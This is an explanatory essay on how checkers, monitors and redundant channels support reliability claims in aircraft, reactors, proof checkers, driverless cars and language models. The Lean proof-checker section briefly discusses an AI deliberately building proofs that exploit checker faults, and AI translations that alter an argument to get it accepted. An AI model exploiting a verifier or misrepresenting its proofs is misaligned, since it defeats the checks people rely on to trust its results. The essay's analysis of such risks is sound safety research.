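A checker's coverage, c, is the share of errors it detects in time, so the probability q that it misses an error is 1 − c. If the main channel makes an error with probability p, the probability that an error occurs and gets past the checker is p(1 − c). With one error in 10,000 uses and a coverage of 99 per cent, one error gets through in a million uses. An independent duplicate with the same error rate would reduce this to one in a hundred million, and the checker would need a coverage of 99.99 per cent to match it.

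Only the coverage of dangerous errors matters for safety. Suppose a program that calculates drug doses makes 10,000 errors. Of these, 9,950 are harmless, such as a dose rounded to the wrong decimal place, and 50 are large overdoses. A checker that catches 9,900 of the harmless errors and none of the overdoses has an overall coverage of 99 per cent but does not make patients any safer.

This could easily happen, because developers have thousands of harmless errors to test a checker on and only a few dangerous ones. Even if a checker caught all 20 dangerous errors in a test, its true coverage of such errors could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.

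### Time and a safe state

The two guidance units on Ariane 5 detected their own error and switched themselves off as specified, but the rocket was lost because nothing else could guide it. A checker needs the system to have a safe state and enough time to reach it. A train can stop and a nuclear reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Its monitor can safely switch off a faulty computer only if another computer or the pilots can take over.

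A command-and-monitor pair is a common way to arrange this. A pair that controls an aircraft's elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose, might work like this:

1. The command channel reads the pilot's controls and the sensors, calculates where the elevator should be and moves it there.
2. The monitor channel reads its own sensors and calculates which positions would be acceptable.
3. If the elevator stays outside that range for longer than a set time, perhaps a fraction of a second, the monitor raises an alarm.
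4. The alarm disconnects the command channel from the elevator.
5. A second pair takes over.

The monitor turns a wrong output into no output, which is easier for the rest of the aircraft to deal with. If it accepts a wide range of outputs or waits a long time before acting, a fault has more time to do harm, but a narrow range or a short delay causes more false alarms. If the monitor is another full computer, the pair usually can't tell which of its two channels is wrong, so both stop. Surviving one fault then takes two pairs, or four computers.

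A simple monitor is cheaper than a duplicate channel, and it can allow the main channel to be cheaper too. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that if a system requires the highest level of software assurance, its main (command) channel can be built to a lower level as long as the monitor meets the highest.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high, but it used only one sensor at a time, even though that sensor's reading could have been checked against the other's.

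On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157. Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors in the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

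The aircraft's two flight control computers took turns at this task. Code7700, a website for pilots, explains that each had access to the other's data but was not allowed to use it. Comparing the two sensors would not have shown which was wrong, but MCAS could have stayed inactive when they disagreed, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing's revised software compares the sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

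Suppose each sensor reads far too high once in 100,000 hours. If MCAS acts on one sensor, it wrongly pushes the nose down at that rate. If it acts only when both agree, and one sensor failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both in the same way, the rate falls to once in ten million hours.

Boeing relied on the pilots to check MCAS. It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Because of this three-second assumption, Boeing classed an MCAS malfunction as major rather than catastrophic, so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not stop it from using a single sensor.

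Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that accidents of modern aircraft have come from wrong requirements, never from a failure to verify that the system met them. They cite MCAS as an extreme example. If they are right, a monitor that only checks whether software meets its requirements would miss the errors that have caused these accidents.

### A Boeing 777 near Perth

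On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth, Australia, on autopilot when the crew saw a low-airspeed warning at about 38,000 feet. The nose pitched up, and the aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, close to a stall. The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth (ATSB, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia*, 2007).

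The unit that measured the aircraft's movements had six accelerometers, more than it needed, and software that excluded any that failed. One had failed four years earlier, and the unit had kept working without it. When another failed on this flight, an error in the software let the unit use readings from the one that had failed earlier. The autopilot and the main flight computers then acted on false acceleration readings.

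*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* reports that the error had been in the unit's original software and that testing had not found it. Two of six accelerometers can fail in 30 possible orders, and each can fail in several ways, so testers can easily miss one combination. Software for handling faults also gets little use in normal service, so its own errors have few chances to appear.

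The "failure masking" in the title is a form of hidden fault. The unit compensated so well for the failure of the first accelerometer that nobody had to repair it, and the aircraft flew for years with a faulty part that a second failure could bring back into use. An alarm that led mechanics to replace that accelerometer would have removed the danger, even if nobody had found the software error.

### The device that chooses between channels

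If two channels need a switch to choose between them, the switch can undo much of what the second channel adds. Suppose each channel fails independently once in 10,000 uses, and the switch fails to change over once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The system then fails about 1.1 times in ten million uses, which is eleven times the squared probability of a single channel failing. If the switch also disconnects a healthy channel by mistake once in a million uses, and nothing reconnects it, the system's failure rate rises to about 110 times the squared probability.

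Littlewood and Rushby describe a case from February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were running dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was supposed to send commands to the pumps. Both had known faults that the rules allowed for flight. The selected computer calculated the right commands but could not transmit them.

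A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The mistaken judgment of which computer was healthy therefore disabled both the backup and the alarm. Investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger a warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest instead monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

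Some systems don't need a switch. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power plant in England, two protection systems monitor the reactor and either can shut it down, so neither has to detect whether the other is working.

### A checker that may have no faults at all

Sizewell B's primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no errors, so the target was at most one failure per thousand demands, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might reasonably hope that it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine a claim about one system's failure rate with a claim that the other has no design faults, leaving aside hardware failures.

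A checker is called perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters, however long it was used. Let p(A) be the probability that the main channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p(B) the probability that the checker is not perfect.

- The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the checker is imperfect. If the main channel works or the checker is perfect, the reactor shuts down.
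- An imperfect checker might still work on most demands, but the calculation assumes the worst, that it fails every time the main channel does.
- Whether the checker is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If the main channel fails on a particular demand, that does not change p(B).

The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complex programs gives the wrong answer because both programs tend to fail on hard inputs. A checker with no faults handles hard inputs as well as easy ones, so whether a checker is perfect doesn't depend on how hard the input is. Therefore q, the probability that the checker fails when the main channel has failed, is at most p(B).

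In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of inputs were hard, two programs that each failed once in a thousand uses failed together once in 10,000. If the second program is instead a checker with a one in a thousand chance of containing any fault, the pair fails at most once in a million uses, however the hard inputs are distributed.

But a one in a thousand chance that the checker contains any fault is a much stronger claim than one failure in a thousand uses, because a large program may contain dozens of faults and still fail very rarely. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p(B) between one in a hundred and one in 10,000 credible for simple software that engineers have analysed thoroughly, preferably with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. They admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. If testing finds even one fault in the finished checker,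 the claim of perfection is false, and they would replace the whole checker rather than repair it.

### Doubt about the two numbers

Engineers don't know p(A) and p(B) exactly, and the same doubt may apply to both. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the designers understood what the system has to do. If they did, p(A) is one in 10,000 and p(B) is one in a thousand. If they did not, p(A) is one in a hundred and p(B) is one in ten. Multiplying the averages gives 1.2 × 10^-5, but the average of the products is 10^-4, about eight times higher. The product rule is correct in each case but not for the averages, because the assessor doesn't know which case applies.

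Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for the probability that something common to both channels is wrong, such as a misunderstood requirement:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p(A) × p(B)

In their example, C is 10^-5, p(A) is 10^-3 and p(B) is 10^-2, so the total is 2 × 10^-5. If better engineering reduced both p(A) and p(B) to 10^-4, their product would fall a thousandfold, to 10^-8, but the total would only halve. The shared term C sets a floor on the total, just as βp does in the beta-factor model. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability below 10^-5 for shared faults.

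Littlewood and a colleague, Povyakalo, later found a way to avoid estimating C. They summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that p(A) is below 10^-4 and 90 per cent sure that p(B) is below 10^-4, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's probability of failure on demand is below 10^-8. But this puts no limit on the failure probability in the remaining 15 per cent of cases. If it were 10^-4 in those cases, the system's average failure probability would be about 1.5 × 10^-5, over a thousand times higher than 10^-8.

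### A checker that acts when it should not

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had correctly detected that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The monitor's designers had considered such readings impossible and treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection, so the monitor triggered a reset.

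The monitor did what its specification required, so even a perfect one would have blanked the displays. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a perfect monitor is only as useful as the property it checks. Here, an implausible reading was a poor sign of a broken connection, and a false alarm had serious consequences, so they think the aircraft needed a different design rather than a better monitor.

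False alarms can also outnumber the failures a monitor misses. Suppose a main channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor has a one in a thousand chance of containing a fault. Dangerous failures then get past the monitor at most once in a hundred million hours. If a faulty monitor raises a false alarm once in a thousand hours, false alarms occur on average once in a million hours, at least a hundred times as often as missed failures. If one false alarm in 50 led to a crash, false alarms would cause at least twice as many crashes as missed failures do.

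A false warning light does little harm because the crew can investigate, but a device that cuts power or blanks displays by itself needs much stronger evidence that it will not act at the wrong time.

### Checking a proof by computer

Mathematics has an especially good safe state, because wrongly rejecting a proof only wastes time. Lean is a language in which people and AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. A relatively small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so even an AI that often makes mistakes can write the proof.

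On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the proof came as Lean code without a paper. Reading its 17 million lines at one line a second would take more than two working years. One checker, con-leche, checked it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

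Proof checkers can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It was wrong, but both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker called nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated faults. The kernel failed to check one part of the proof, and the version of nanoda used checked that part but missed a different error in it.

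A proof would hardly ever slip through two such gaps by chance, but an AI that searches for faults can build one that does. Littlewood and Rushby's product rule allows for this because it assumes that an imperfect checker fails whenever the main channel does. The probability that the checker has any exploitable fault is then what matters. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit faults in Lean without being asked to.

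Some experts doubt that a second checker is worth having. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, compares using one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught them all. The mistakes were found by a deliberate search rather than in submitted proofs, but they show that the two checkers do not share all their faults.

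Lean's developers have also tried to make faults less likely. Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults. Con-ron, a version in another programming language, guards against these, since both languages' tools would need to have the same fault to let a false theorem through.

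The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron had declined to check it because they did not support one of its constructions. Declining was the safe way to fail, and newer software resolved the problem.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker shows that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. If an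 error instead made a statement too easy, an AI could prove it without proving the intended theorem.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. The formal statement is two lines long, uses definitions that experts had vetted, and was already in Lean's main library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

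Other statements are much harder to check. The Xena blog describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding its formal statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily assume so.

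A formal proof also doesn't show that a written version of the argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get it accepted. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the written one. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem is still true, but mathematicians who want to understand why cannot rely on the written argument.

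## How anyone can know that a failure is that rare

Nobody can prove how often a pump or a flight computer will fail in service, so engineers have to estimate it from tests and past use. If a failure should happen less than once in a billion hours, they have probably never seen it.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose a unit fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5 per cent when λ is 3/n and lower when λ is higher. So n hours without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to uses, so 3,000 uses without a failure support a failure probability below one in 1,000 per use, with the same confidence.

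| Failure rate to support | Hours without a failure | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10^-5 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10^-7 per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10^-9 per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

A single failure during the test would increase the hours needed by more than half.

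Even a large fleet has flown too little to support the figure in the bottom row. If a particular failure had never occurred in the A320neo family's 44 million flight hours, that record would support only the claim that its rate is below about 7 × 10^-8 per hour, 70 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that computer systems built to survive faults are so expensive that a manufacturer can rarely test more than ten.

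Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking how long a system that has not yet failed will keep working. For someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without a failure, the probability that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. An assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours and concludes that the system will probably last a million must have believed that almost as strongly before the test.

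Developers can improve a program by correcting each fault that testing reveals, but progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended such trends for six programs until each would fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the last fault that had to be corrected would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so earlier testing is weaker evidence about the corrected program.

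Simulation can speed up the testing of systems that rarely have to act. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion simulated demands without a failure. If each computer simulated one demand per second, 95 computers could run them all in a year.

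With that many tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the simulator and the protection system rest on the same wrong assumption, and that this assumption would make the real system fail on one demand in 10,000. This alone adds 10^-7 to the average probability of failure, a hundred times the target, and more simulated demands would not reduce it. Simulation also saves little time for flight controls, which typically process ten or more inputs a second throughout a flight.

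### Redundancy as a way to prove reliability

If two channels fail independently, each needs a failure rate of only about 3.2 × 10^-5 per hour for the probability that both fail on a one-hour flight to be 10^-9. To support that rate, each channel must run for about 95,000 hours without a failure. Ten units of each channel, running at the same time, could complete the test in 13 months.

Downer argues that redundancy is as much a way to prove reliability as to achieve it, and that designers who must prove reliability with numbers almost have to use it, even where it might add risk.

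The proof can also become easier if a person is part of the system. Downer notes that if a pilot, rather than a device, chooses between two channels, regulators assess the pilot separately from the aircraft. The FAA's guidance treats numerical estimates of crew error as unfeasible, and lets a manufacturer assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Boeing made this kind of assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

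The larger problem is that testing two channels separately doesn't show how often both fail together. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second, each with a failure probability of one in a million per run, and a voter that takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about 10^-8. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can say only that the probability lies between zero and about 1 per cent, and that upper limit is a million times the figure for independent failures.

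A long test can easily miss the difference between independent and correlated failures. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in ten million hours. In a test lasting 100 years, each version would fail about nine times, but there would be a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. An engineer who took that result as evidence of independence would underestimate the risk of joint failure a thousandfold.

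Testing the pair together takes as long as testing a single unit for the same failure rate. To support a joint failure rate below 10^-9 per hour, the pair has to run for three billion hours without failing together.

Butler and Finelli also doubt that a formula could predict joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. Engineers could trust such a formula for extremely reliable programs only after checking it against many such programs, each tested for over 100,000 years. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their students' programs failed often enough to compare, but no experiment of practical length could confirm independence for programs that hardly ever fail.

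Experience with earlier projects helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if a method has succeeded on all of n similar projects, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8 per cent. Butler and Finelli are more willing to assume independence for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, though they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption either.

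### What service records show about q

Service records can help put a limit on q, the probability that a backup fails when the main channel has failed. If the main channel has failed N times and the backup has worked every time, the probability of that record is (1 − q)^N, which is about 5 per cent when q is 3/N. The record therefore supports a q below about 3/N. After 300 such failures, q is probably below 1 per cent. If two similar channels run side by side, N counts the failures of only one of them, so 300 failures spread evenly across both support a q below 2 per cent.

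Multiplying this bound by the main channel's failure rate gives a limit for the pair without assuming independence. If the main channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and q, the probability that the second channel fails when the main one does, is below 1 per cent, the pair fails less than once in ten million hours. But showing that q is below 1 per cent takes 300 main-channel failures in which the second channel works, and a main channel this reliable needs 30 million hours to fail that often. The rule of three gives the same limit directly from 30 million hours without a double failure. Reaching 10^-9 per hour would take 30,000 main-channel failures, which is again three billion hours.

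The method therefore saves time only if the failures come from other equipment. An older model that fails once in 1,000 hours would fail about 30,000 times in 30 million hours, and a large fleet can fly that many. If none of those was a double failure, engineers could apply the resulting bound on q to a newer model that fails a hundredth as often.

They would have to assume that q had stayed the same. That is doubtful because q, like beta, can rise when engineers remove independent failures but leave the shared causes. If the shared causes remained as frequent as before, q could be up to a hundred times higher in the newer model, and the pair would be hardly any safer.

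Records also have to come from conditions like those the equipment will operate in. Thousands of engine shutdowns in clean air would show that the other engines usually keep running, but not whether they would in volcanic ash. A bound on q is more useful for common failures with familiar causes than for the rare conditions most likely to disable both channels.

### What certification does instead

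Manufacturers calculate the 10^-9 figure from the failure rates of components, and the FAA does not ask them to demonstrate it by testing the complete system. The FAA accepts that these rates are imprecise, so a result up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" 10^-9. Even a lower result is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also imposes rules that do not depend on probability.

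The most important rule is the ban on catastrophic single failures. A manufacturer has to show that the aircraft survives if a bolt breaks, even if it calculates that the bolt breaks only once in a trillion hours. Survival is usually much easier to establish than the failure rate, because engineers can break a bolt on purpose, or analyse the consequences, without waiting for one to break in service.

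The FAA makes an exception for a failure that "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would agree simply would not occur, but it does not allow manufacturers to use probabilities to argue for the exception. Downer quotes almost the same words from the argument that a DC-10 could not lose all three hydraulic systems. Flight 232, a DC-10, lost all three. The exception spares manufacturers from analysing absurd failures, but it relies on experts having thought of everything that could go wrong.

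Manufacturers also look for shared causes of failure in three ways:

- A zonal safety analysis examines the aircraft area by area for things that could damage several systems at once. In the DC-10's tail, for example, it would look at the lines of all three hydraulic systems.
- A particular risk analysis starts with an event such as a bird strike or a burst tyre and works out everything it could affect.
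- A common mode analysis checks whether supposedly independent channels share a design, manufacturing or maintenance error. Identical software in two guidance units, as on Ariane 5, is an obvious candidate.

Some shared causes are harder to spot. The FAA's examples include protective devices that disconnect several components when they overheat, and a single sensor that supplies data to several systems. Engineers who find such a cause can often remove it without knowing how frequently it would have led to a failure. But searching for shared causes does not produce a value for q, and a calculation cannot reveal a cause that the analysts never considered.

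For software, certification sets a level of rigour rather than a failure rate. The aircraft software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence and more checking by people who did not write the code. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The FAA accepts this approach because complex systems have too many possible states to test them all. The committee that wrote the standard gave no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

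Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators in effect require a very low probability of failure and then accept evidence that cannot show it. They argue that if 10^-9 reflects a real judgment about acceptable risk, it should apply to design errors as well as broken parts. Defenders of the standard have since used their argument to support the opposite conclusion, that the standard rightly does not require 10^-9 for software because nobody can demonstrate it. Other engineers reject such probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think using them makes it easier for engineers to deceive themselves.

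In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini replied that uncertainty remains even if nobody puts a number on it, and that engineers cannot decide which practices are best without asking which make accidents less likely. They found little evidence of how much the recommended practices help. For example, nobody was systematically recording how often properties that developers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They also think careful development is better evidence for the kind of claim made about a possibly perfect checker, that a program has no faults, than for a claim that it fails at a particular rate.

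Another option is to require less reliability from each program. At the time of the 1993 paper, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Testing can feasibly support that figure, since by the rule of three it takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A plant that needs a lower risk must then have a separate protection, and its safety again depends on q.

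### Why airliners are safer than anyone could prove

Downer accepts that aircraft are generally about as safe as regulators predict, but attributes this mostly to experience with earlier models. Regulators have detailed records of those models and insist that new designs closely resemble them. In Downer's view, the reliability calculations are largely a performance for a public that expects an objective number.

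Downer's MIT Press Reader article *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains why the calculations can be expected to go wrong eventually. Each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to allow for causes of failure that are roughly ten times as obscure, which makes them more likely to overlook one that matters. Downer calls the resulting accidents "rational accidents" because the engineers' mistaken beliefs were reasonable.

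The safety record is strong evidence that airliners are safe, but weaker evidence that manufacturers' calculations are right. In 2025 there was roughly one fatal accident per ten million flight hours from all causes. The world's airliners fly about 85 million hours a year if the average flight lasts 2.2 hours, which is enough to measure a rate of that size. It is not enough to confirm that any particular failure condition has a probability below 10^-9, and the overall record could be good even if one condition were far more likely than its manufacturer calculated.

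The record supports the way the industry develops software. Manufacturers verify software mainly by code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof, yet Bloomfield and Rushby trace no modern accident to this step. The mistaken requirements behind MCAS fit Downer's account because, although the 737 MAX resembled earlier 737s in many ways, their long record provided little evidence about a new function.

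The FAA partly agrees with Downer. Its guidance describes probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgment and allows manufacturers to cite the service record of similar systems. But Downer probably undervalues the calculations, which can reveal that a backup needs more frequent tests or that a design depends too heavily on one part. They are better for exposing a bad design than for proving a good one, because they may leave out shared causes of failure. Those causes usually make the true risk higher than calculated, so a design that misses the target even when the calculation assumes independence will usually miss it by more in practice, and a design that meets the target on paper may still miss it.

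In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the practices behind aviation's record are hard to transfer to other technologies. Littlewood and Strigini describe one reason, which is that building confidence through small changes works less well for software. A series of small changes can justify confidence if each stays in service long enough to produce a convincing record. But in some large programs, developers eventually reach a point where a correction is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

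Nuclear power has far fewer operating hours to learn from than aviation, a problem Downer discusses in a paper comparing reactors with jetliners. The world's roughly 400 power reactors accumulate at most about 3.5 million operating hours a year, around 4 per cent of the airliners' total. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely more on calculated probabilities, with less experience that could reveal errors in them.

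## Redundant AI systems and AI models that check each other

Developers of driverless cars have the same difficulty proving safety as aircraft and reactor designers, because they would have to drive a very safe car an enormous distance to show how safe it is. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tries to solve this with redundancy. One of its subsystems uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each has to detect every relevant object without help from the other. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development car that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone.

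A more traditional design merges data from all the sensors into one picture of the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that this design has no independent channels, even where the sensors cover the same area, because the car probably cannot build an accurate picture if one type of sensor is missing.

### Multiplying the error rates of two sensing systems

The argument goes back to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which argued that testing each subsystem on about 100,000 examples could replace testing the whole system on about a billion. The argument requires only approximate independence, so the subsystems can fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, as long as the excess stays within a known factor.

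In a later version described in MacSurfer's *Car safety*, Mobileye argued that if each subsystem makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, both should fail together no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion. By the rule of three, showing that one subsystem meets this rate takes 90,000 hours without an error. Mobileye puts the requirement at tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a merged system.

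Multiplying hours by hours gives square hours, so the calculation must count two errors as simultaneous if they fall within the same hour. If each error lasts only a second, independent errors would overlap about once in 1.6 trillion hours. Mobileye's figure is therefore very cautious if the subsystems are independent, but it could be far too optimistic if they are not.

| q, the chance that the second subsystem errs when the first does | Both err once in |
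|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000, as Mobileye's calculation assumes | 900 million hours |
| 0.1% | 30 million hours |
| 1% | 3 million hours |
| 10% | 300,000 hours |

At a q of 1 per cent, the excess over multiplication is a factor of 300, so approximate independence is still a demanding condition.

There are good physical reasons to expect q to be fairly low. Radar works in darkness that can blind a camera, and a camera can see colours and road markings that radar cannot. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, the company's head, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. But the two subsystems can still fail together. Both might miss a child behind a parked van or misjudge an object that was rare in their training data, and an error in a shared map could mislead both.

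On its website, Mobileye still describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, and says it validates the subsystems separately. But the company no longer bases its safety argument on failure rates alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) write that matching human drivers' average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient. The developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. This addition is sensible because a car with a good average could still make a mistake that any careful driver would avoid.

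### An early test with neural networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether redundant neural networks fail independently. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and machines.

The correlation between two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the networks on separate sets of images lowered the correlation, from 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters, but changing a network's structure made almost no difference. Even with separate training images, each network misread about 10 per cent of the letters, and when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62 per cent of the time.

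Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The correlation fell to about 0.25. All five networks were wrong on about 3 per cent of digits, roughly 30 times as often as if they had failed independently. Training the networks to make different mistakes helped a little, but training them more strongly to do so made the individual networks much less accurate.

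Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that showing directly that driverless cars are safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera images. Labelling them would cost about a third of Germany's annual economic output. With two independent subsystems, the number of images would fall to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the subsystems' errors would raise it to 37 billion. At the lowest correlation found in the experiments, redundancy would reduce the testing at most tenfold. Showing that a correlation is low enough to ignore would take about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

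The experiments used toy images and simple networks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a later review, describes one statistical model for independent sensor errors and another for dependent ones, and concludes that the savings depend heavily on the system. The 2021 experiments do not refute Mobileye's claim, but they make it unreasonable to assume independence without measurements from real sensors on the same roads.

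### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have no separate sensors. They receive the same text, so any independence has to come from how developers built them.

If two models are both wrong, comparing their answers would reveal a problem only when the answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

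| Collection of multiple-choice results | Models | Same wrong answer | If they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages leave out the cases in which the second model is right, so they are not values of q. If the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, comparing answers would miss 30 per cent of the first model's errors.

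Random choice is also a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are so tempting that people would choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects for how attractive each wrong answer is.

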